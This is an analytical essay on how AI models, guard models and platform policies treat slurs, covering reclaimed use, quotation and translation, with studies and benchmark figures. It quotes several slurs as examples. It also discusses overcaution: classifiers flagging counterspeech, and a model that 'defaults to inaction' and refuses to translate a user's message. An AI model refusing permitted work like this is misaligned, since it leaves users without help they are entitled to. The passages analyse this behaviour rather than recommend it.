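Replacing the word with "gay friends" would be a worse mistake, because it would lose the camaraderie and imply that he had insulted them. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Understanding Black Users' Perceptions of AI-Supported Writing Technology* that participants found an AI tool's corrections hurtful and alienating when it failed to recognise common names and expressions from African American English.

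The AI can't check that the user is gay, but this matters less for an edit, because the word is already in his draft and a refusal wouldn't remove it. The draft is better evidence than his claim, because it shows whether the affection is consistent and whether the story becomes hostile to someone outside the circle of friends. A bigot could fake an affectionate story to make gay men look bad, and an AI would probably be fooled sometimes. Refusing every such draft would prevent that, but it would also turn away users who are telling the truth.

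A reply is different because the AI is speaking for itself. The user might enjoy hearing a chatbot call his friends the f-word, or even ask it to, and his invitation would resemble the permission Kennedy describes. But that permission covers one relationship, and people who know nothing about it could see a screenshot of the reply. The AI could instead say "Your friends sound like a great crowd," which is just as warm and avoids the risk.

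If the user had written "my friends" throughout and asked for a more camp version, the AI would have no reason to think that he accepts the f-word. Being gay wouldn't mean that he does, just as being Roma didn't determine how people in the Romanian survey felt about the word for them. The AI should leave the word out or ask him.

"Queer" needs much less caution. An AI can write about queer history or a Queer Studies course in its own voice, because this use is now open to everyone. When it describes a particular person, it should still use the word that person prefers, since some people still use "queer" as an insult. It should also avoid treating "queer" as a synonym for "gay". The word has already lost much of the defiance that its reclaimers intended, and AI systems write so much text that their habits could affect how a reclaimed word spreads.

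## What do AI companies' published rules say about slurs?

Whether an AI keeps the f-slur in a gay user's story depends in practice on its developer's rules, and perhaps on the policy of a guard model that screens the text afterwards. People can write such rules without choosing a theory of slurs, but the wording still makes some feature decisive, such as the word itself, the attitude behind it or the reader's reaction. A rule can therefore resemble one theory more than another, whether or not its writers intended it.

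### Hateful content in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) prohibits models from generating "hateful content targeting protected groups", meaning groups defined by traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. This content includes "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". Models may still refer to or depict hateful content when it is "properly contextualized" for critical, analytical or educational purposes, as long as they don't "endorse or legitimize" it.

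OpenAI had updated the document twice more by August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* cover principles for teenage users, false premises and how models describe their own abilities. Neither summary mentions hateful content, though both updates also included small edits.

The word "includes" can be read in two ways. Every slur might count as hateful content wherever it appears, which would make the rule a ban on words with an exception for education, much like the ban Anderson and Lepore describe. Or slurs might count only when someone uses them to demean a group. The second reading fits the rest of the rule better, because OpenAI groups slurs with other demeaning language and asks whether the model endorses what it depicts. Endorsement matters little to a prohibitionist but a great deal on a semantic account and on Jeshion's. OpenAI's wording doesn't favour either of those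 two over the other.

The articulation account, which traces a slur's offensiveness to its usual sound or spelling, fits the published rules worst. If it were right, writing a slur backwards would remove most of the problem. But OpenAI treats disguised disallowed content, for example text written backwards or in another language, as equivalent to the content itself.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how it expects a model to handle a quotation, although the example illustrates the rule on extremism and involves no slur. A user asks for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of the harm. OpenAI approves of a reply that quotes an antisemitic line from the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. It rejects a reply that quotes the same line and notes only that the slogan was common at the time. Both replies mention the line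 without using it, so mentioning is apparently not enough. But the rejected reply also leaves out the explanation the user asked for, so the example doesn't prove that every quotation needs a condemnation. An analysis should be enough for the historian in case B, who wants to know what a slur in an old letter meant.

OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can override them, and the ranking separates Draco's three ways of being rude:

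- "Damn" falls under a guideline against swearing, which a user can override just by asking the model to talk like a pirate.
- "Know-it-all" falls under a default against abusing individuals, which a user can override explicitly. In OpenAI's example, a balding professor asks for a roast and gets jokes about his hairline.
- "Mudblood" falls under the hateful-content rule, which neither users nor developers can override.

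A gay user therefore can't authorise the f-word the way the professor authorises jokes about his hair. OpenAI makes no explicit exception for reclaimed words, so a model could reply to him with one only if affectionate use doesn't count as hateful content. OpenAI lists artistic contexts for erotica and gore but not here, which matters for the novelist in case D.

Case A is much easier. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who taunts a schoolmate for being gay has run out of ideas. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to write taunts about anyone's identity and offers to help with jokes that put nobody down. The refusal doesn't depend on whether the taunt would have contained a slur.

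### Translating a message that contains a slur

Suppose Hermione receives a message in a language she can't read, pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a translation. The message calls her a mudblood. Whether OpenAI's rules allow an accurate translation depends on how the company classifies hateful content. It sorts disallowed content into three groups:

- Prohibited content, which models must never produce, even when they are transforming a user's own text. The only thing in this group is sexual content involving minors.
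- Restricted content, such as dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data, which models may produce only when transforming text the user has supplied.
- Sensitive content, "such as erotica or gore", which models may produce in suitable contexts, such as education or medicine, and when transforming a user's text.

OpenAI's transformation exception covers translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying and correcting text. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text can do little extra harm with a translation of it, and could get one from other tools anyway. But the exception applies only to restricted and sensitive content, and OpenAI says it doesn't override any other policy. It is unclear whether the exception covers hateful content, because the hateful-content rule comes after the heading about sensitive content but OpenAI doesn't describe hateful content as sensitive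 in the rule itself.

If hateful content counts as sensitive, the model can translate Hermione's message. Otherwise the ban applies, and Hermione can't lift it. She would have to rely on the exception for critical, analytical or educational contexts, which doesn't obviously cover wanting to know what somebody has called you.

The permissive reading is more plausible. The position of the rule supports it, and so does OpenAI's statement that only sexual content involving minors is prohibited even in transformations. That statement would be false if hateful content were prohibited there too. OpenAI also gives content moderation as a legitimate reason to transform or classify such material, and moderators spend much of their time on hateful posts.

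A model that isn't sure, however, may see a conflict between the ban on hateful content and the transformation exception. Both are rules at the highest level, and when two such rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction". It would then refuse to translate, and Hermione wouldn't know what the message said, though everyone else in the conversation would. OpenAI could prevent this by adding a sentence that classifies hateful content as sensitive.

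Even on the permissive reading, the exception lets the model work only with material from the user's own text, without adding disallowed content. Case C fits well, because the slur in the complaint comes from the abusive message and the rest of the complaint is harmless. Case E fits only in part. The model could correct a sentence in which the user calls his friends the f-word, but writing him a new one would be more than a transformation. The model could also label existing posts for a moderator, but apparently could not write new slurs to train a classifier, since OpenAI rules out new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate.

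### Rules and judgement

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies mainly on the model's judgement. A gap in the rules is therefore less likely to block Hermione's request, because it doesn't have to fit a category before the model can help. The model can also consider features that different theories emphasise, such as who is speaking, what the text commits its author to and who will read it. But users can't easily predict the answer, or point to a clause when they think the model got it wrong.

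Either kind of document describes what a company intends, and its models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its specification. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their companies' documents by generating 20 prompts for each statement and having language models judge the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's earlier constitution 84 per cent of the time. For Google, the study used a set of rules from 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow, and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with them 64 per cent of the time. The tests covered all kinds of behaviour and the models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models handle slurs.

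Ahmed and colleagues found that when a statement was ambiguous, the judges sometimes marked a reply as a violation even though it respected the statement's spirit. The same could easily happen with OpenAI's rule on slurs. A judge that read the rule as a ban on words might fail a model for quoting "mudblood" in a good history lesson.

### From toxicity scores to written policies

Google's Perspective works without a written policy of this kind. Its developers asked people to rate comments on a scale from very toxic to very healthy, and trained a model to predict the ratings. Their definition of a toxic comment, as quoted by Discourse, was a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make you leave a discussion". That definition doesn't mention groups, contempt or meaning. A website couldn't instruct Perspective to allow quoted slurs. It could raise the threshold, but that would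 also let through more abuse.

Perspective API is closing this year. Its closing notice cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and offers websites no direct help with moving to another service. The closure also affects researchers, because Perspective had become the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from that dependence. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to rerun old experiments that used its scores.

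*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how platforms are turning to language models that apply written policies. In principle, a platform can add an exception for quoted slurs without collecting new ratings or retraining a model. But no policy anticipates every case, so the model has to decide the rest. For instance, if a policy bans "hateful slurs" without mentioning reclaimed ones, how the model treats a reclaimed slur depends on what it has learned about such words.

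Some newer systems are also less adjustable than this suggests. Chance and Chang compared four built for moderation and could not change the policy through the prompt in two of them, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The table compares the wording of all four with Perspective's.

| System | What it looks for | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Comments likely to drive readers away | None in particular; it measures offence |
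| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for personal characteristics | Semantic or expressivist |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Attacks on identity, explicitly including racial slurs; positive references to a group are allowed | Prohibitionist in part |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" | Expressivist |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | "Toxic Language & Hate Speech", with no definition | None identifiable |

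Llama Guard 3 takes its wording from a list of 14 hazards drawn up by MLCommons, a group with members from industry, universities and civil society. Chance and Chang argue that in-group speakers who use a reclaimed slur don't demean anyone, so a faithful reading of the policy would allow their posts. That is right for the friendly greeting between two muggle-borns but, as they acknowledge elsewhere, not for every in-group use, since members of a group sometimes use the slur to put each other down. The policy should also allow quoted slurs, if Liu is right that quoting a slur derogates nobody.

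ShieldGemma's policy is harder to apply to a sentence like "I love mudbloods, they are my favourite wizards". The sentence breaks the policy if "mudblood" counts as a racial slur, but it also refers to the group positively, which the policy allows. ShieldGemma gives the sentence a single score, based on how much more likely it is to answer "Yes" than "No" when asked whether the text violates the policy. Chance and Chang counted a score above 0.5 as a violation in their tests. The score doesn't show which part of the policy prevailed. The policy names only racial slurs, so a slur for gay people, such as the f-word, would have to fall under its general ban on attacking people's identity.

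OpenAI's moderation categories come closest to expressivism, but they mention hate where Jeshion would mention contempt. The speaker who praised the mudbloods' food looks down on muggle-borns without seeming to hate them, so the hate category, read strictly, might not cover his remark. OpenAI's separate harassment category covers harassing language towards "any target", so it could apply to Draco's "know-it-all" too. Both categories produce scores, as Perspective does.

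WildGuard's developers list a category for hate speech but don't define it, so there is hardly any wording to interpret. Its output shows only whether a request or reply is harmful, not which category it falls under. It was built mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, so a website that used it on ordinary posts would be going beyond its main purpose. A later section covers how well these systems handle reclaimed slurs in practice.

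### Meta's list of words and its exceptions

Meta has published more detailed rules than the other companies on when people may use a slur. *Hateful Conduct*, its policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", often because of their ties to historical discrimination, oppression and violence. This definition is close to Antony's lexical account, on which a slur is offensive because of its history.

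The verb "describes" raises the problem of negation again. "Hermione is a mudblood" clearly describes her with a slur. "Hermione is not a mudblood" arguably doesn't, although a muggle-born reader might well report it. "'Mudblood' has eight letters" describes nobody, so it shouldn't need an exception.

Meta allows people to repeat slurs in order to condemn or report them, and to use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way", where their intention is clear. It also allows for satire, and may remove a post if the intention is unclear. These exceptions fit awkwardly with the claim that slurs intimidate people "inherently", since an inherently intimidating word should intimidate even in a friendly greeting. They fit better with Bianchi's account of reclamation, in which a reclaimed use succeeds only if hearers can tell that the speaker rejects the old contempt.

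Meta's policy relies on lists of slurs. In *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), Meta explains that regional teams propose slurs for each market after collecting at least 50 posts that contain each word and studying how local people use it. The teams review the lists every year and can remove a word that is no longer offensive. The lists therefore resemble the bans Anderson and Lepore describe more than they resemble a simple string filter, although Meta's staff make the final decision and the targeted groups can only advise.

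The 2022 procedure is also relevant to case F. When a post contains a slur from another language, Meta's software flags it for reviewers in every market. A Mandarin filler word could be flagged this way if its English spelling matches a listed slur. Reviewers should then allow the post, because the procedure permits a listed word used with another meaning. But when they lack context and no other exception applies, Meta tells them to lean towards treating the post as a violation. This default most affects short, friendly posts, which give reviewers little context.

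Five such mistakes appear in the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation. Meta had removed all five posts and restored them once the Board asked about them:

- In Greece, a drag queen used a Greek equivalent of the f-word for themselves on a podcast.
- In Germany, a Turkish speaker joked about shocking other Turks in Berlin, using a Turkish equivalent for themselves.
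- In Ecuador, someone greeted a friend with a word that has been a slur for Indigenous and mixed-race people but is often affectionate there.
- In the United States, a white rapper answered a Black rapper's verse by replacing the n-word with a slur for white people.
- In India, a video told the story of a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name includes a caste name that people have also used as a slur.

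Meta restored the two videos from Greece and Germany because the speakers were referring to themselves. It restored the Ecuadorian greeting because of how people in the country commonly use the word, without needing to establish the commenter's background. It restored the rapper's post because of its first-person phrasing, and the Indian video because its caption showed that it was about history. The rapper's word wouldn't be a slur under Mühlebach's definition, but Meta's policy protects every race.

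Meta later concluded that its policy had allowed all five posts, so the mistake was in how the company applied it. Only one of the five was in English. The Oversight Board chose these cases from users' appeals, so we can't tell from them how often Meta makes the same mistake. The Board had already recommended that Meta let users say in an appeal that an exception covers their post. Meta has since let users add more context to an appeal, so the person in Berlin can at least explain who is speaking.

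## Does quoting a slur still do harm?

Meta lets people repeat a slur to condemn it, and OpenAI lets its models depict hateful content for educational purposes. Both exceptions assume that a quoted slur does less harm than one aimed at somebody. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, mostly in Italy. Some asked people how offensive a reported slur sounds, and others measured what people did after seeing a slur.

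### How offensive does a reported slur sound?

In three studies, Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019) found that reporting slurs and ordinary insults made them less offensive, but not harmless (*How bad is it to report a slur?*). Their conference summary, *That's what he said* (Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio, 2018), describes the method. Participants answered online, in Italian, rating the offensiveness of single words from 1 to 7, then of sentences like "Peter is a jerk", and finally of reports in which one person says that another person said such a sentence.

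Participants rated slurs as more offensive than insults when the words appeared on their own. Surprisingly, they rated "Peter is a jerk" as more offensive than the same sentence with a homophobic slur. Cepollaro and colleagues suggest that this is because the slur also tells the hearer that Peter is gay, whereas "jerk" only insults him. Offence ratings are therefore a poor guide to derogation, since the sentence with the slur disparages every gay man and "Peter is a jerk" disparages only Peter.

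In *Slurs and Negation*, Carrus and Panzeri (2016) asked 132 Italian students to rate how offensive words were on their own. The students then imagined overhearing strangers and rated how offensive each speaker was on the same scale.

| Where the word appeared | Slurs | Other insults |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| In a question | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| After "if" | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| In a report of someone else's words | 3.83 | 3.63 |
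| After "not" | 3.05 | 2.19 |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the others because it shows students' ratings of a word, not a speaker. Comparing the report with the question is fairer, and the students still rated the person reporting a slur more favorably than the person asking the question.

The low score for negation surprised Carrus and Panzeri. They suspected that some students had heard "Leo is not a ..." as an objection to the slur, so they asked another 100 students to finish such sentences. About a third of the endings did object to the word, for example by adding that Leo is homosexual. For the Italian equivalent of the f-word, 47 per cent did. This favours Hom and May's view that a speaker who negates a slur derogates nobody. It is harder for them to explain why questions and "if" hardly lowered the ratings.

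A later experiment, by Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2023), in *Slurs in quarantine*, compared a plain statement with three ways of reporting it:

- Draco said: "Hermione is a mudblood."
- Draco said that Hermione is "a mudblood".
- Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood.

All three kinds of report sounded less offensive than the plain statement, but still offensive. The version without quotation marks sounded more offensive than the full quotation for slurs, but not for ordinary insults. Cepollaro and colleagues think speakers use quotation marks to dissociate themselves from a slur.

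Bolinger's account would explain why only slurs show this difference. Someone who quotes Draco exactly has to use his word, but someone who paraphrases him could have said "muggle-born", so keeping the slur looks like a choice. "Jerk" has no neutral counterpart, so someone paraphrasing has no better word to choose.

People also disagree a lot about quoted slurs, which averages don't show. In *Words in Motion*, Tenchini (2021) reports answers from 121 Italian undergraduates about one slur, again an equivalent of the f-word. When Ann called Paul the word, 84 per cent found her offensive or very offensive. When John reported that Ann had said it, 34 per cent thought the same of John, while 33 per cent didn't find him offensive at all. Asked to compare the two, 66 per cent found Ann more offensive, 29 per cent found both offensive and 4 per cent found John more offensive.

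None of these Italian studies set out to ask the people whom the slurs target. *Testing Theories of Slurs* (Van Nice, 2021), an undergraduate thesis, surveyed 101 LGBT+ people in the United States, 71 of whom finished. They found slurs offensive in reported speech and also when a speaker merely mentioned them. Van Nice recruited people through LGBT+ organisations and businesses and by word of mouth, so her sample may not be typical. Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Beyond their semantic and evaluative tone* (Carnaghi and Bianchi, 2025) describes a study in which more prejudiced participants found slurs less offensive.

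### What the ratings mean for the theories

According to the simplest form of prohibitionism, John breaks the ban just as Ann does and should offend people just as much, yet he plainly offends them less. Anderson and Lepore could add that people judge a breach less harshly when the speaker has an excuse, but then the excuse, rather than the ban, explains the difference.

A pure meaning account has the opposite difficulty. On Hom and May's theory, John has said nothing against gay men, yet a third of the students found him offensive or very offensive. Hom and May can reply that John offended the students without derogating gay men, but that explanation is an addition to their account of what slurs mean.

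On Schlenker's theory, hearers can attribute the contempt to either Ann or John. That could explain why the students disagreed, but not why 29 per cent found both speakers offensive. Alessandro Capone, who writes on indirect reports, treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so Ann bears most of it and John bears a little for not leaving the word out. *That's what he said* judges the results compatible with Capone's view, and they also fit Jeshion's, which combines several mechanisms. On that view, Ann expresses contempt and breaks a taboo, whereas John might only break the taboo.

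### What people do after seeing a slur

A quotation could offend nobody and still make readers treat a group worse. Carnaghi and Bianchi review three experiments on heterosexual participants that bear on this:

- Carnaghi and Maass (2007) showed people either the f-word or "gay", followed by a string of letters, and asked them to decide quickly whether the string was a real word. Stereotypes of gay men came to mind equally easily after either word. Positive words came to mind less easily after the slur.
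- Fasoli, Maass and Carnaghi (2015) had people divide imaginary money between a programme to prevent sterility, which people associate with heterosexuals, and one to prevent HIV, which they associate with gay men. People who had seen a slur favoured the sterility programme more than people who had seen "homosexual".
- Fasoli and colleagues (2016) found that people kept further away from a gay man after exposure to the f-word than after "gay" or a common insult.

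In the first experiment, the slur appeared on a screen and wasn't applied to anyone. This is closer to a mention than to an insult, yet the slur still affected how people thought. The result gives some support to Camp, and to LePore and Stone, who think that a slur can bring to mind a perspective or a set of associations whatever the speaker intends. The neutral word activated stereotypes just as well as the slur did, which is a problem for the idea that slurs do harm mainly through stereotypes.

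These results come from comparing bare words, so they can't show whether quoting a slur in a history lesson makes readers more prejudiced, or whether attributing the slur to a bigot or explaining what is wrong with it removes the effect. They also concern how bystanders think about and treat gay men, not how a gay man feels when he reads the word.

None of these studies tested a quotation from an AI. The students in Carrus and Panzeri's study overheard strangers and didn't know why the speaker was repeating the slur. A user who asks a chatbot for the exact wording of a message knows why the slur is there and has little reason to suspect that the chatbot shares the sender's contempt. On the other hand, people may expect more politeness from a company's product than from a stranger. It would take an experiment to find out whether a slur does more or less harm when a chatbot quotes it.

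### When a mention is wrong

Some mentions may be wrong even if they have no bad effects. According to *No Harm, Still Foul*, expressing a derogatory attitude involves both showing and endorsing it. A patient who wants to change and tells her therapist "I hate gay people" shows hatred without endorsing it. A bigot who mutters a slur in an empty room does both. Under the article's inheritance principle, there is a reason not to express any attitude that is morally defective. Other reasons can outweigh that one, as they do for an undercover agent who has to talk like the racists he is investigating.

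Most people who quote a slur aren't endorsing it. It would be unreasonable to accuse a witness of slurring because she repeated in court what she had heard. But quoting a slur isn't always innocent. At a rally in New Hampshire in 2016, a supporter of Donald Trump shouted a crude word for his rival Ted Cruz. Trump told her he never expected to hear that from her again, repeated the word to the crowd and called it terrible. *No Harm, Still Foul* argues that this was objectionable because the repetition had no worthwhile purpose and Trump's record made his disapproval hard to believe.

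A user could try the same trick on an AI by asking for a long list of slurs for muggle-borns, each followed by a sentence of disapproval. The AI would learn little from the disapproval and would do better to ask what the list is for, since a content moderator may need one.

For teaching and academic work, the same article gives fairly specific advice:

- If the audience will recognise a masked form, use only that.
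- If they won't, give the word in full once and avoid it afterwards.
- If any example will do, choose a less vicious slur.
- Make clear why the example is there.

It advises extra caution when the audience includes members of the target group who already know the word, because hearing it again teaches them nothing. In *Slurring without nouns*, Schaden and Gasparri (2025) follow a similar rule. They print an unfamiliar slur, such as one from another language, in full the first time and censor it after that. They censor familiar slurs every time.

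### The classroom dispute

The law professors Randall Kennedy and Eugene Volokh are more permissive. In *The New Taboo* (2021) they defend teachers who quote epithets accurately for a serious purpose. They argue that quoting a word differs from using it, and that future lawyers will have to deal with these words because courts quote them too. Anderson and Lepore's silentism is the opposite policy. *No Harm, Still Foul* falls between the two, accepting the distinction but denying that mentioning a slur is always permissible.

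Nearly every English speaker knows which word a teacher means by "the n-word", so saying the full word aloud adds little except the risk of hurting someone. Kennedy and Volokh's case is much stronger for an obscure slur, because a euphemism wouldn't identify the word. It is also stronger for written sources, because a student who reads the original will see the word anyway.

Whether a teacher should say the word and whether anyone should punish them for saying it are separate questions. Laurie Sheck's university investigated her for possible discrimination after her question about the James Baldwin film, and quickly cleared her. She could have made her point with "the n-word", but that criticism of her teaching is hardly a reason to investigate her.

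### The old letter and the complaint

The theories differ on how an AI system should answer the historian in case B, who asks what a slur in an old letter meant, and the user in case C, who asks for a complaint that quotes an abusive message.

| Account | B: explaining the letter | C: writing the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Write it in full; an explanation says nothing against the group. | Write it in full; any claim it makes is the sender's. |
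| Expressivist | Write it in full and attribute the contempt to the letter-writer. | Write it in full, in quotation marks. |
| Prohibitionist | Describe it, as "the word in your letter". | Describe it, unless the ban exempts evidence. |
| Articulation | Mask it or refer back to the letter. | Mask it and attach the original message. |

In case B the practical difference is small. The historian has already seen the word, so the AI can usually call it "the word" or "this term". If the AI needs to write it, for instance because the historian has misread the handwriting or wants other spellings to search for in an archive, it should do so once. Refusing to explain the word would protect nobody, and the historian might mistake a vicious insult for an ordinary name of the period, or the reverse.

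In case C the AI should write the slur in full by default, because the user has asked for a quotation, she has already read the message, and the person handling the complaint needs to know what it said. The AI should also quote the sentence directly. "He wrote, 'Get out, mudblood'" gives the actual words, whereas "He called me a mudblood" could be a paraphrase, as Anderson and Lepore point out about reports in general. Direct quotation also sounded less offensive in the Italian experiment. If the user would rather not see the word again, the AI can mask it in the complaint and tell her to attach the original message.

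### What masking loses

In a legal complaint, a euphemism for a slur can change the accusation. Most people take "the f-word" to mean a swear word, so a complaint that a manager "used the f-word" may leave a tribunal thinking that he only swore. Asterisks are more precise, but if the complaint quotes a message as "mudbl\*\*d", readers can't tell whether the sender or the complainant typed the asterisks unless the complainant notes who masked the word.

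A dictionary entry has to show the word because readers look it up by its spelling. The people who most need the entry are often learners who have come across the word but don't know it is a slur. *No Harm, Still Foul* accepts mentions that teach such learners not to use a word. The example sentences don't need to repeat the slur, and an AI writing the entry can put the warning before the definition.

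Masking works especially badly in translation. If Hermione can't read the original language, she can't understand a foreign slur with two letters missing, and she can't tell from "[offensive term]" whether the sender insulted her or her parentage. The AI should give the nearest equivalent and say how strong the original is. Equivalents are easy to misjudge. In *Second Language as an Exemptor from Sociocultural Norms*, an experiment in Poland, the offensive words participants used when translating into English averaged 3.35 for offensiveness, compared with 3.06 for the originals. That study tested people, but an AI translator could also make a message much more offensive than the original.

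A court transcript records what people said, including their euphemisms. One witness may say "mudblood" and another may say "the M-word". If the transcriber masks the first, the two answers look alike, and an appeal judge cannot tell which witness repeated the slur. An AI transcriber should therefore keep the word in the official record. The court can publish a masked copy for everyone else.

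## Can AI systems tell using a slur from mentioning it?

An exception for quoted slurs helps people only if the software applying it can recognise a quotation. The exception matters most for counterspeech, which answers or refutes hateful speech, often by quoting it. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people who work for organisations that deal with online hate. One complained that people quote someone to call them out, "but that will get picked up by the system". The complaint was justified for the classifiers of the time. Some recent language models are far better at recognising quotations, but researchers have tested only a few.

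### Counterspeech in HateCheck

HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short English texts for testing hate speech classifiers. It contrasts hateful statements with harmless ones that use similar words. Adapted to muggle-borns, three of its patterns are:

- Hateful: "Muggle-borns are scum."
- Counterspeech that quotes: "Statements like 'muggle-borns are scum' are deeply hurtful."
- Counterspeech that refers: "You have to stop calling muggle-borns disgusting."

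People find these texts easy to classify, since Röttger and colleagues kept only those that at least four of five annotators labelled the way the researchers intended. They tested two commercial services and two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, each trained on a different collection of tweets. The table shows the percentage of texts each system classified correctly.

| Classifier | Counterspeech that quotes | Counterspeech that refers | All hateful texts |
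|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first collection | 26.6 | 29.1 | 75.5 |
| BERT, second collection | 32.9 | 29.8 | 65.5 |
| Perspective | 15.6 | 18.4 | 89.5 |
| SiftNinja | 79.8 | 79.4 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja did well on counterspeech only because it flagged almost nothing. Perspective caught 98.6 per cent of plain statements like "muggle-borns are scum", but it also flagged 84.4 per cent of the texts that quoted such statements to condemn them. It was more accurate with swearing, correctly allowing 98 per cent of harmless sentences that contained swear words.

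### Teaching a model the distinction

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, asked whether such mistakes come from confusing use with mention. They used pairs of harmful statements and replies that rebut them. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and recruited volunteers wrote the replies to misinformation. In one pair, someone says that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces that charge to medieval stereotypes. The study covers harmful language in general, and the examples in the paper repeat claims, not slurs, so the results are only indirect evidence about slurs.

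In one task, the models had to say whether a text used or mentioned hateful language. In the other, they had to say whether a text was hate speech, which is what a moderator wants to know. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Model | Counterspeech mistaken for use | Use mistaken for mention | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0 | 14.8 | 25.6 | 13.3 |
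| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 | 20.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 20.0 |
| Perspective (identity attack) | Not tested | Not tested | 21.1 | 33.3 |

Telling use from mention was harder with misinformation. GPT-4 mistook 23.4 per cent of the corrections for use and flagged 10.2 per cent as misinformation. A specialised fake-news classifier flagged 97.9 per cent of the corrections.

Gligorić and colleagues argue that confusing use with mention leads to the moderation errors. Across misinformation and hate speech together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the replies it had misclassified as use and 4.5 per cent of the others. But most of that difference comes from misinformation. For hate speech alone, the figures were 12.5 and 6.9 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-4 also misclassified a fifth of the counterspeech as use but flagged less than a tenth of it, so a model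 can often make the right moderation decision without correctly distinguishing use from mention.

They then tried to teach the distinction through the prompt. The fullest version defined use and mention, explained that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave worked examples and told the model to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4 flagged 1.6 per cent of the counterspeech instead of 8.9 per cent, and the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 per cent. Its false alarms on misinformation fell from 10.2 to 4.2 per cent. The trade-off was worse for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose false alarms on misinformation fell by almost three-quarters but whose correct detections fell by more than a quarter.

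A more lenient prompt also gives people a reason to disguise hate as counterspeech, as Trump did when he repeated a supporter's insult, ostensibly to deplore it. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their test pairs contain no fake counterspeech, so the results don't show how large the risk is.

### Newer language models

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four current Chinese models for *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026). All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on hateful and harmless texts. The weakest, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate in order to challenge it. In 2020, Perspective got only 27 of the 173 right.

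MiniMax's explanations identified the hateful phrase as a quotation but still treated it as objectionable. One described the text as repeating a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". Asking people to review only the cases where the model reports low confidence wouldn't help much, because MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 90 per cent for 84 per cent of its mistakes on the benchmark.

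Small models can still be very bad at telling use from mention. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three of them on HateCheck. The best, Llama-3-8B, misclassified 93.75 per cent of one group of statements opposing hate, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" HateCheck has been public for years, and Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was trained on it, so good scores may partly reflect memorisation.

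Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote new pairs of test sentences about women, in a mixture of Hindi and English called Hinglish. Both sentences in a pair contain the same slur. One means "She was called [slur]" and counts as misogynistic, while the other means "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" and doesn't. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so a model that flags everything scores zero. A frontier language model got every pair right. The best of the simple classifiers labelled 93 per cent of the sentences correctly but only 82 per cent of the pairs. It missed some of the insults but never flagged the counterspeech.

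The labels on these pairs are open to question, though. "She was called [slur]" reports what somebody said, so it is a mention on the usual definition. The pairs test whether a model detects condemnation rather than whether it can tell use from mention. A woman who reported the abuse without condemning it would be counted as using the slur.

No published study seems to have tested the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on quoted slurs. Wang and Song leave Western models to later research. Since inexpensive Chinese models now handle most of HateCheck, the newest Western ones probably do too. But HateCheck's examples of counterspeech are short and state outright that the hateful words are wrong, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model handles long arguments, sarcasm or plain reports.

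### Guard models and moderation services

The evidence on commercial services is older. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries in 2024 to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including Perspective. They sorted 928 false alarms by apparent cause. Counterspeech accounted for between 6 and 9 per cent of each service's false alarms, and slurs in harmless text for between 5 and 23 per cent. Because these are shares of false alarms, they don't show what proportion of counterspeech a service flags.

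There is hardly any direct evidence on guard models. Chance and Chang ran several of them on 300 social media posts, each containing a slur. WildGuard flagged nearly all the posts, including every reclaimed use. Annotators could label a post as a quotation, a recollection or a discussion of the slur, among other things, but WildGuard flagged too many posts for these differences to have affected its decisions much.

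Other guard models make the opposite mistake. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four guards raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models, but that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of harmful texts and ShieldGemma 50.2 per cent. A low false-alarm rate may therefore mean only that a guard flags little, as with SiftNinja.

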